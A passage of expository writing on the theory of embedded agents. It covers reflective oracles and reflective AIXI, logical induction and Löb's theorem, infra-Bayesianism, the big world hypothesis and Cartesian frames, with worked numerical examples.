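Wyeth and colleagues also explain how their class avoids the impossibility results. Nachbar had shown that four reasonable conditions can't all hold. One of them, purity, requires roughly that for any random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one that only ever makes moves to which the random strategy gives at least some minimum probability. The reflective class violates purity, by a diagonal argument. It contains a strategy that works through a numbered list of all programs. On round *t*, this strategy asks the oracle what program *t* would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so on the round matching its number it makes a move that the diagonal strategy never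 makes.

Foster and Young's argument is harder to dismiss. They add a tiny random amount to each payoff, so that heads might be worth 1.0000313… instead of 1. Two actions are then almost never exactly equal in value, and a rational player randomises only when they are. Without randomising, the players in Matching Pennies either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class includes only games that a program could describe, which excludes almost all such amounts. They also say the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that the two actions are exactly equal in value. The reply is correct, but it makes the players' behaviour depend on the oracle balancing their beliefs exactly.

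Bayesian agents that don't know what game they are playing may never reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two such agents play Matching Pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But both have dogmatic priors, like the agent that never moved because it expected ruin if it did. Each is nearly certain that it would get no more reward if it broke its pattern, so neither changes its play.

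Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that moving will ruin it will still move in about one stretch in a hundred. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent does this in any computable environment, then for any margin ε, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time.

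Agents can meet this guarantee and still do badly, because it measures a policy only against the reward still available. Suppose the robot under the anvil picks the hypothesis that doing so is harmless, and pulls the rope. Once the anvil has fallen, no policy can earn the robot any reward, so whatever it does next counts as a best response. The agents also learn only from what happens, so they can remain wrong about how the others would react to moves that nobody makes.

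### How closely a computer could approach the oracle

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers. If one could, a second program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about the second program's own output, and then produce an output that makes the answer wrong. However, Leike and colleagues show that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right value, although nobody can tell when it has settled.

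Their method searches for answers in stages. At stage *k*, it proposes answers to the first *k* queries in multiples of 1/2^*k*, such as eighths at stage 3. It tests them by running the programs in those queries for *k* steps and checking for violations of the rules. If the proposal passes, the search extends it to the next query, using finer fractions. If no extension works, the search goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has finitely many options, so the search returns to it only finitely often, and every answer eventually settles.

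AIXI itself is not limit-computable, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI*, although a version that comes within a chosen margin of the best expected reward is. Reflective AIXI, which can model its equals, is therefore easier to approximate in this sense than AIXI, which cannot. Wyeth and Hutter give this as their main reason for favouring reflective AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues show that limit-computable strategies are also enough for their own results, including those for games in which players have more than two actions.

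### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model its opponents as parts of the world, but it still plans as if it will choose perfectly on every later turn. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own later actions and picks the action that will bring the most reward given those predictions. The original work on Self-AIXI assumed a class of policies that includes the agent's own, and Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct one.

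Self-prediction helps when someone offers a robot 2 points for half its memory. Suppose that ten turns remain, each good choice earns 1 point, and the damaged robot would choose well only half the time. Under AIXI's formula, the offer is worth 2 + 10 = 12 points. An agent that predicts its own choices can value it at 2 + 5 = 7, less than the 10 points it gets by refusing. The agent still needs some reason to expect that losing memory will make it choose badly.

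*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a general theory on this idea. Like joint AIXI, its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, each of which produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. Unlike joint AIXI's, these hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, or a variant that the paper calls the reflective universal inductor. The paper proves that the agents then have a grain of truth about themselves as well as about one another. The regress of agents predicting one another's predictions ends in a fixed point that all the agents can find.

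Because a single hypothesis covers both the agent and everything else, the agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two agents may be similar because they are copies of one AI model, or because they arrived separately at the same solution. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *s* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3*s* on average, and defecting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 − 4*s*. Cooperating is worth more when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Against an exact copy, *s* is 1, so the agent cooperates and gets 3 points.

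This is evidential decision theory, which not everyone accepts. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. It recommends defecting, because one agent's choice doesn't affect the other's, and defecting adds at least a point whatever the other does. The agents that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano defined reason causally, so they would defect against their own copies, even though the oracle lets them correctly predict that the copies will defect too. An agent's ability to predict itself therefore doesn't settle whether it should cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that embedded agents ought to reason evidentially, because the similarities between them are real features of their world. A causal decision theorist can accept that the similarities are real but deny that they are a reason to cooperate.

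The paper also proves that a prior favouring simple universes always makes an agent's policy informative about its surroundings, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. For example, suppose the agent's policy takes 10 bits to describe, and an instruction to run it twice takes 2 more. The universe with two copies then has a weight of 2^−12. A universe where the second agent has a different 10-bit policy takes 20 bits and has a weight of only 2^−20, but there are about a thousand such universes, with a combined weight of about 2^−10. The agent therefore starts with a probability of about one in five that it faces a copy, compared with one in a thousand if the second agent's policy were chosen independently.

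That is not enough for cooperation with the payoffs above. If an opponent who isn't a copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, *s* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the agent defects. Suppose, however, that the agent has already seen its opponent match its answers to three unrelated yes-or-no questions. A copy was certain to match all three, and any other opponent had a one-in-eight chance of doing so. The odds of facing a copy rise from 1:4 to 2:1, *s* rises to 5/6, and the agent cooperates.

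The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the actual similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, it is best given what the agent believes about those similarities. The convergence theorem covers only the subjective kind, so two unrelated agents could cooperate forever because each mistakenly believes the other is its copy. Since neither defects, neither discovers that the other would have cooperated even if it had defected.

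The paper suggests its agents as a theoretical model of current AI systems built on large predictive models, which also predict both their own actions and what they observe. The comparison is reasonable for this joint prediction, but the convergence theorem also assumes a grain of truth, which the paper's agents get from a reflective oracle that chatbots don't have.

### What the agents get from sharing an oracle

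These results remove one objection to the idea that an agent can have a correct model of a world it belongs to. Diagonal arguments don't prevent an agent from correctly predicting itself and its equals, provided that it predicts probabilities and that the others randomise in the right places. The oracle ensures both, and all the agents have to use the same one. It can randomise its answer independently each time an agent consults it, but the probabilities for a given question have to be the same for every agent.

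Suppose two cars approach each other and each must keep left or right. They pass safely if both keep to the same side. There are three Nash equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal chances. Each equilibrium corresponds to a reflective oracle. If both cars use the "left" oracle, each correctly predicts that the other will keep left. But if one uses the "left" oracle and the other uses the "right" oracle, each is certain that the other will keep to the same side as itself. They then crash, even though both oracles obey all the rules and neither car has reasoned badly.

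British drivers also agree to keep left, but they learned to do so from laws, lessons and other drivers. The theory has no equivalent of this learning, because the agents have the same oracle from the start. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. It is most plausible for one agent predicting itself, since that agent can use the same oracle for both jobs.

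Limit-computability doesn't remove the difficulty. Two computers that run the same search in the same order will eventually agree on every answer, but until then one may have revised an answer that the other still uses, and neither can determine which of its answers are final. If they search in different orders, they may converge to different oracles and never agree.

The oracle also supplies answers that an embedded agent would have to compute on its own hardware. Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, but only because the laws of those worlds can use the oracle too. As far as anyone knows, no physical process answers such queries. A robot that tried to approximate the answers would have to store every guess in its own memory, which is smaller than the world it is trying to predict.

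## Reasoning with a model smaller than the world, from 2016

An agent with a reflective oracle doesn't have to work out what follows from its beliefs. A robot with an ordinary computer does, and often has to act before it has finished. It might know the exact program that controls a lift but not have time to work out where the lift will stop. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of things one already knows.

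*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about logical facts. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies D, and by the laws of probability a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it. A perfect Bayesian would then have to be as sure of D as of 1 + 1 = 2, although 10 per cent would be a more sensible probability for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

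### Prices, traders and proofs

Logical induction is a way of assigning such probabilities on an ordinary computer. It treats degrees of belief as prices in a market, which has three parts:

- The **deductive process** publishes a growing list of proved sentences. By day *n*, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
- The **market** gives each sentence a price between $0 and $1 every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a belief of 30 per cent.
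- A **trader** is a strategy for buying and selling shares at each day's prices. It must be efficient, which means that the time it takes to prepare its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't jump from buying to selling at a single point.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader could have lost at most the $4.50 it spent in the first nine days. From day 10 on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

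The definition also counts profits on sentences that nobody can prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. Ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every case that the published proofs leave open.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This relaxes an older test of rationality, which requires that nobody can offer you a set of bets that you are sure to lose. Only someone who knows every logical truth could pass the older test, because anyone who has proved a theorem you haven't can win money from you. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, presents the relaxed test as a partial solution.

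Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market. It works as follows:

1. List all the efficient traders. Give each one a budget, and scale down its orders whenever it might lose more than that.
2. Combine them into one large trader, in which traders further down the list count for less. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
3. Each day, consider a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Its orders vary continuously, so by Brouwer's theorem there are prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices it buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and can't make a profit.
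4. Search for fractions so close to those prices that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars on day *n*. Its total gain is then always below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1.

The combined trader therefore can't exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

An inductor can price sentences accurately before they are proved. Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes vastly longer on each input than on the one before. The sentence "on input *n* the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but slow to prove. Even so, the inductor's price for the *n*th such sentence on day *n* tends to $1. If it kept falling to 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make a 10-cent profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after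 checking enough of them.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense and the market would still satisfy the criterion, so the criterion doesn't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day. The program is also impractically slow because it finds each day's prices by trying one set after another. It needs more time and memory every day, so a robot with a fixed memory could not run it for long.

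Ideally, an agent that checked more and more cases of a true general law would eventually become certain of it. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method lets an agent do this while also keeping an open mind about unproved sentences and staying even weakly consistent. Logical inductors keep an open mind, but they are not guaranteed to become certain of such laws.

### A sentence about its own price

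Because an inductor is a program, it also prices sentences about its own prices. For each day *n*, let Sₙ be the sentence "on day *n*, the price of Sₙ is below 80 cents". If the price is below 80 cents, Sₙ is true and a share is worth $1, so the price was too low; otherwise Sₙ is false and a share is worth nothing, so the price was too high. No price is right, just as the forecaster at Holton's box had no right answer.

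Even so, the price of Sₙ on day *n* gets closer and closer to 80 cents:

1. Suppose the price is 75 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader can buy a share on one of those days. Sₙ is true, and a proof of it will eventually appear, because anyone can check it by recalculating that day's price. The trader then collects at least 25 cents in profit and waits for the next such day. It never risks more than $1 and its gains have no limit, which the criterion rules out.
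2. Suppose instead that the price is 85 cents or more on infinitely many days. A trader can sell a share for at least 85 cents on one of those days. Sₙ is false, so the trader never has to pay anything out. Again its gains would have no limit.
3. The same argument works for a margin of 1 cent, or any smaller margin. So for every margin there is a day after which the price stays within it.

The continuity rule requires the trader in step 1 to reduce its orders gradually as the price rises from, say, 75 to 77 cents, which doesn't affect the argument. The rule matters more for the existence of the market. If a trader could buy below 80 cents and sell at 80 cents or above, there would be no price at which it stopped trading.

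Each Sₙ is true if that day's price falls slightly below 80 cents and false otherwise. The proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 per cent, and no efficient trader can pick out the true ones well enough to profit.

Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor uses no randomness, so an outsider with more computing time can calculate the day's price to enough decimal places to see whether Sₙ is true. The inductor's estimate of its own present belief is almost perfect, but slightly less accurate than the outsider's can be. It can do the same calculation later.

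### Löb's theorem and trusting one's later self

An agent that keeps thinking has to decide how far to trust the conclusions it will reach tomorrow. For agents that rely on proof, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this surprisingly hard. It applies to the same formal systems as Gödel's theorems. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. One proof uses Gödel's second theorem:

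1. Suppose the system proves "if P has a proof, then P".
2. Add "not P" to its axioms. The enlarged system can now prove that P has no proof in the original one.
3. If P has no proof in the original system, then adding "not P" causes no contradiction. So the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So adding "not P" does cause a contradiction, which means that the original system proves P.

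A consistent system can therefore prove "if this sentence is provable in the system, it is true" only for sentences it can prove anyway. Suppose a robot acts only on what it can prove. On Monday, it tries to prove that if it proves on Tuesday that a shelf is safe to climb, then the shelf is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for shelves it could already prove safe on Monday. The self-rewriting agents that Fallenstein and Soares studied face the same difficulty.

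An inductor's current prices reflect trust in its later prices. Suppose it prices a conjecture at 30 cents today. Its price for the same conjecture, on the assumption that the later price will be above 95 cents, is at least about 95 cents. Today's price is also about equal to the average of the later prices it expects. If it assigns equal probability to next month's price being 10 or 90 cents, today's price should be about 50 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit by trading today and reversing the trade next month.

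This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, since the inductor never proves that its later beliefs will be true and only assigns them a high probability. The guarantee is approximate, and it applies in the long run to whole series of sentences. It also allows for cases where the later self will be wrong. One example is the sentence "my price next month will be below 50 cents". If the inductor assumes that next month's price will be exactly 50 cents, it prices this sentence at almost nothing, because the sentence would be false, but if it assumes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it prices the sentence at about 50 cents.

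An inductor similarly learns to trust arithmetic. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, it learns to be nearly certain on day *n* that no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols reaches a contradiction. But its price for the unrestricted sentence "arithmetic is consistent" does not converge to $1, because the axioms prove neither that sentence nor its negation.

Lucas seems to have drawn too sharp a contrast when he allowed minds, but not machines, informal grounds for trusting themselves. The inductor follows rules at every step, yet it becomes confident, without proof, that long searches for a contradiction will fail.

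### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey published online in 2018 and revised in 2020, Demski and Garrabrant brought together several problems, including logical uncertainty. They introduce the survey with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. Wyeth and Hutter later compared AIXI to such a player. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

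Emmy's position differs from Alexei's in four ways:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

These complications overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, and then it is unclear which actions count as her output.

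Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problems. One is decision theory, or how Emmy can compare actions when she will take only one of them. Löb's theorem causes trouble here too, because an agent that searches for proofs about its options may prove that taking $10 would get it nothing, and so take $5 instead. Another is robust delegation, or how an agent can make a more capable successor that still shares its goals. A third is subsystem alignment, or how an agent can stop its own parts from working against it.

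The fourth problem is how Emmy can model a world that is too big for her. AIXI succeeds because it can represent every possible world and work out all the consequences. Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy needs more than an approximation of this that takes less computation. They don't object to AIXI's running time, since a theory can ignore computing limits and still explain something.

Probability and logic fit together badly. "Embedded Agency" compares probability to a pair of scales on which each possible world is a weight, and an observation removes some of the weights. It compares logic to a tree that grows from its axioms without end. If Emmy, the paper's embedded agent, has not worked out what a hypothesis predicts, she can't tell whether an observation should count against it. Treating each new proof as an observation and updating by Bayes' law doesn't solve this, because no computable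 probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. She would have no correct hypothesis to start from, and her beliefs would swing back and forth as the proofs came in. The paper gives logical induction as an example of a way to avoid this.

Emmy also needs models that leave out most of the detail. A warehouse robot can't plan its day atom by atom, so it thinks in terms of crates and shelves. If a crate starts to leak, it may need to switch to a finer model, then translate between the two models and decide what to do if they disagree. It may also have trouble interpreting its goals. If its goal is to keep the crates dry, and its best theory of the world turns out to include only atoms, it has to work out what the goal now means. This problem is known as an ontological crisis. People seem to handle it quite well. They still care about their friends after learning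 that their friends are made of atoms, perhaps because what they value was never defined at that level.

Finally, Emmy has to find herself in her model. AIXI's model of the world has a slot for the agent, as a game has a place for a player. Emmy might instead keep a record of what she knows by introspection, a hypothesis about the physical world, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. A robot's bridging hypothesis might be that it sees red whenever a certain memory cell in the machine next to the loading door holds a 1. Lewis's gods had a complete hypothesis about their world but lacked a bridging hypothesis.

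Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that this is the right design. Each physical hypothesis describes the world as if from outside it, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel called a view from nowhere, and we don't imagine babies learning that way. But the design does explain how an outside description could become useful to the knower it describes. A technician who gives two identical robots an accurate plan of the building still hasn't given either robot a bridge between the plan and its own observations.

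### When every hypothesis is false

If Emmy is too small to hold a true hypothesis about her world, realizability fails, and her beliefs may never settle. For example, an agent's beliefs about a fair coin can swing widely if the agent considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and starts with even odds.

The logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.6 starts at 0. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to the logarithm. Each tail subtracts the same amount. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the log odds take a random walk in steps of about 0.405.

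After 100 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 10. The log odds are then about 4, so the agent favours one hypothesis by more than 50 to 1. After 10,000 tosses the difference is typically about 100, and the odds are around 4 × 10^17 to 1. But the difference follows a random walk that is certain to return to zero again and again, so more tosses don't make the agent settle on either hypothesis.

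If the agent had stayed at even odds between the two hypotheses, it would have correctly predicted heads with probability 0.5 every time. Bayes' law moves it away from even odds by shifting weight toward whichever hypothesis fits the tosses better, though both are wrong. Once the agent has settled on 0.4 or 0.6, it loses about 0.03 bits per toss compared with someone who knows that the coin is fair, or roughly 29 bits in a thousand tosses. This is compatible with the guarantee that a Bayesian never does much worse than its best hypothesis, because the best hypothesis loses just as much.

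Demski and Garrabrant list other things that can go wrong without realizability. The agent may be badly calibrated, as it is here when it gives heads a 60 per cent chance and heads comes up half the time. Its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may be wrong about what causes what. They also note that AIXI's guarantees about prediction still hold without realizability, but the known guarantees about its actions do not.

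Adding 0.5 to the list would fix the problem for this coin. An embedded agent may not be able to make a similar fix, because the missing hypothesis about its world may be too big to add.

### Partial hypotheses and the worst case

In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can use partial hypotheses, which specify some features of the world and leave the others open. In the simplest version, a partial hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent calculates each plan's average reward under every distribution in the set and chooses the plan whose lowest average is highest.

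Suppose the agent's partial hypothesis is that every toss of the coin has a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. Somebody offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss lands heads.

| Price of the ticket | Average gain in the worst case | Average gain with a fair coin | Does the agent buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cents | 5 cents | 15 cents | Yes |
| 45 cents | −5 cents | 5 cents | No |
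| 55 cents | −15 cents | −5 cents | No |

A Bayesian whose estimate had drifted towards 0.6 would pay 55 cents for the ticket, expecting to gain 5 cents on average, but would actually lose 5 cents on average. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses the ticket at that price. Because it is cautious, it also refuses the ticket at 45 cents, which would have been a good buy.

The set contains the fair coin, a coin whose bias changes with the weather, and a coin that another agent secretly controls within those limits. The partial hypothesis can therefore be true without describing the weather or the other agent. If it is true, the agent can rely on an average gain of at least 5 cents per ticket bought at 35 cents. This makes the approach attractive for a knower smaller than its world.

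The theory weakens realizability but still requires at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses to be true. A hypothesis that allowed every probability from 0 to 1 would certainly be true, but the agent would then refuse every ticket, because in the worst case it would never win. The hypotheses have to be broad enough to include the real world and narrow enough to be useful, and the theory can't supply them for a world nobody has studied.

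If the agent updated on evidence by simply applying Bayes' law to each distribution in its set, a different distribution might become the worst case after each observation, and the agent might abandon a plan it had good reason to choose. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this by tracking the reward at stake in the outcomes that didn't happen. Kosoy later extended the theory to agents that are physical parts of their world, and called the extension infra-Bayesian physicalism.

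### Agents that must never stop learning

An agent can also cope with a large world by continually replacing a small model instead of looking for a permanent one. A robot that can store a map of only one aisle can redraw the map whenever it changes aisles. Under the big world hypothesis, the world is always bigger than the agent, so an agent often makes the best use of its limited capacity by adapting for as long as it runs.

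Researchers who test this idea usually impose a limit on the agent, such as a cap on its memory. In December 2025, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues published *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, which instead derives the limit from the agent being part of its environment. They consider environments that can run any program and are governed everywhere by the same local rule. One example is the Game of Life, the grid of living and dead cells that Orseau and Ring used, where each cell's next state depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours.

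An agent in such an environment is a finite group of cells, and the environment computes the agent by applying its usual rule to them. If the agent is a 10-by-10 square, you need to know its own 100 cells and the 44 surrounding them to work out its state one step ahead. For two steps, you need the surrounding 96. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the agent gets its input from these surrounding cells, the rest of the grid acts on it exactly like the environment in a standard learning problem, where the agent receives observations, takes actions and can't see much of the world. The dualistic picture is then correct for this part of the grid, even though the same rule computes both the agent and its surroundings.

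The agent's capacity is always limited, however large it is, because it has a finite number of cells in an infinite grid. For example, an agent with 3 bits of internal memory has eight internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps, and from then on it repeats itself. It therefore can't output 1 on every hundredth step and 0 on all the others. An agent with 7 bits has 128 states and could do this, but it would fail if the 1 were due every thousandth step.

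To give such an agent something to aim for, Lewandowski and colleagues define a measure called interactivity. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y*. If we write down the agent's inputs and outputs as a string, then

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

An agent scores highly if its future behaviour is complicated, but much less so to someone who knows its past. For the next 1,000 bits of behaviour, the figures might be:

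| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A complicated routine that builds on its past | 600 | 50 | 550 |

They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that greater capacity allows a higher score. They also propose that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting, a thesis they admit is speculative. An awkward case for this thesis is an agent that once recorded 1,000 coin tosses and now replays them. It would score about 980, since its future is complicated but easy to produce from its past, yet it isn't adapting to anything. It still respects the limit on capacity, because it needs 1,000 bits of memory to store the tosses.

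Nobody can compute K in general, so the experiments use a substitute that avoids this case. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its behaviour. The score is the total error the predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the total error it would make if it kept learning. If the frozen predictor's errors add up to 40 and the learning predictor's to 15, the score is 25. Once a predictor has learned the recording perfectly, both totals are zero, so the score is zero.

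Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if an agent pursuing this score ever stops learning, it does worse than it could have. This follows almost immediately from the definition, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy. The theorem shows that for at least one goal an agent should never stop learning, whatever its capacity, but not that this is true of every goal in a big world. A thermostat, for example, can do its job perfectly well with a fixed rule.

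In the experiments, the agent has no outside world. It observes only its own previous action, which is a list of numbers, and has to choose actions that its predictor can follow only by continuing to learn. The predictor is linear, so its forecast is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. A neural network with several layers chooses the actions. The layers are linear in one version and contain ReLU units in the other. ReLU units, which are standard in modern networks, output zero when their input is negative.

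The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions showed no pattern that the predictor could learn. The linear network kept its score up by producing waves whose shape kept changing. A fixed linear rule could predict a short stretch of these waves, but only a rule that kept changing could follow them for long. Making the linear network wider raised its score slightly, while adding layers raised the score a lot and made the network oscillate more.

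The result about layers is surprising because stacking linear layers doesn't let a network calculate anything new. If one layer doubles a number and the next triples it, a single layer that multiplies by six does the same. Lewandowski and colleagues explain that the larger network can change its overall rule more quickly. So the extra layers seem to help it adapt faster, without letting it represent more of the world.

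They take the ReLU network's failure as a sign that such networks struggle to keep learning, which other researchers have also reported. The test's design may be partly responsible, since a linear predictor can probably predict a linear network more easily. The networks also ran as ordinary programs rather than as patterns in a grid, so the experiments test the proposed goal but not the account of embedding, which rests on the proofs.

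## Where a description puts the line between agent and world, from 2020

Lewandowski and colleagues made a square of cells into an agent by drawing a line around it. The grid follows the same rule on both sides of that line, so an outsider with a complete record of every cell could have drawn it somewhere else, or not at all. We therefore need to know whether a full description of a world settles which of its parts are knowers, and what they know, before we ask whether an outsider can describe a knower completely. Several theories since 2020 have addressed this, and in each the describer has to choose something before her description includes an agent. The world then limits what she can say about that agent.

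### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, who co-developed logical induction, published a theory of agent boundaries on an online forum in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) presented part of it to philosophers. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each entry is the possible world that results. In symbols, a frame over a set of worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's possible states, and *a* · *e* is the world in W that they produce together.

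For example, a woman is about to leave the house and can see whether it is raining. There are four possible worlds, since she either has her umbrella or doesn't, and the day is either wet or dry. She has four options:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
| Carry if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, dry |
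| Carry if it is dry | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, dry |

Garrabrant defined what an agent controls and observes using only the table. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) restates both ideas, which come to this:

- An agent **controls** an event if one of its options guarantees the event and another prevents it, whatever the environment does.
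- An agent **observes** an event if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of following the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't.

The woman controls whether she has the umbrella, because "carry" guarantees it and "leave" prevents it. She observes the rain, because she can follow any one row if it rains and any other if it doesn't. Following "carry" in the rain and "leave" otherwise, for instance, is the row "carry if it rains". The table contains every such combination, because its four rows cover every way of matching her decision to the weather. She doesn't control the rain, since every row has rain in the first column. She can prevent getting wet but can't guarantee getting wet, because no option gets her wet on a dry day.

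No agent can both control and observe the same event:

1. Suppose that an agent does both to an event S. Then it has an option *a* that guarantees S and an option *b* that prevents it.
2. Because it observes S, it also has an option *c*, which is "follow *b* if S happens, and *a* if it doesn't".
3. Look at any column. If *c* leads to a world in S, that world must be the one *b* leads to, which is outside S.
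4. If *c* leads to a world outside S, that world must be the one *a* leads to, which is in S.
5. Both cases are impossible, so the agent has no such option.

For the woman, option *c* would be to leave the umbrella behind if she is carrying it and carry it if she isn't. The forecaster faced the same impossible task with Holton's box. But the proof covers only one frame. If we make a new table starting at noon, when she is already out, the umbrella can be one of the things she observes.

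### One world, several frames

The same four worlds fit into other tables, with other agents:

| What counts as the agent | Its options | What it controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, after looking outside | The four above | The umbrella | The rain |
| The woman, before looking outside | Carry, leave | The umbrella | Neither |
| The weather | Rain, dry | The rain | Neither |
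| The woman and the weather together | All four worlds | Both | Neither |

The third frame is the first with its rows and columns swapped, which Garrabrant and colleagues call its dual. The weather can be treated as an agent mathematically, though this may seem silly. It is more natural to treat a company as one agent or, at another level of description, to treat its sales department and its janitor as agents too.

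The choice of worlds also matters. If the outsider records only the weather, all four rows of the first table become "rain, dry". Garrabrant and colleagues count identical rows as one option, so the woman has only one option and no longer appears to choose anything.

The definitions also have the odd result that a rock observes everything if it is treated as an agent with only one option. Any two of its options are the same, so it automatically passes the test for observing. To exclude the rock, the describer has to require that an agent have more than one option, and then say what a rock's options are.

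The outsider's complete record might show that it rained on Tuesday and that the woman took her umbrella, which fits both "carry" and "carry if it rains". The outsider can find out which it was by running a copy of her on a dry day. But if the woman is deterministic, no copy of her in the same state on the same rainy day will ever leave the umbrella at home. The row "leave" is in the table only because the describer counts it as something she could have done. Soares had the same difficulty with the robot in the Heating Up game. Cartesian frames don't resolve it, because they assume from the start that the agent is free to choose among its options.

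### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, a group mostly from Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that agency always depends on choices like these. They start from a common definition, on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system has each of these four properties requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

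- **The boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the world. Polanyi's practised stick-user would count it as part of herself. Software raises the same question. If a learning program uses a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers.
- **The source of action.** A bird flaps its wings, but a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. To make this distinction precise, researchers draw up a causal model, and whether the model contains an agent can depend on which variables they put into it.
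- **The goal.** We can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour whatever, because every action then does equally well.
- **Adaptation.** A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold, so its output changes. But it always follows the same rule, so in another sense it never changes.

Abel and colleagues say openly that their argument is philosophical. They have no formal proof, and no exact definition of a reference frame.

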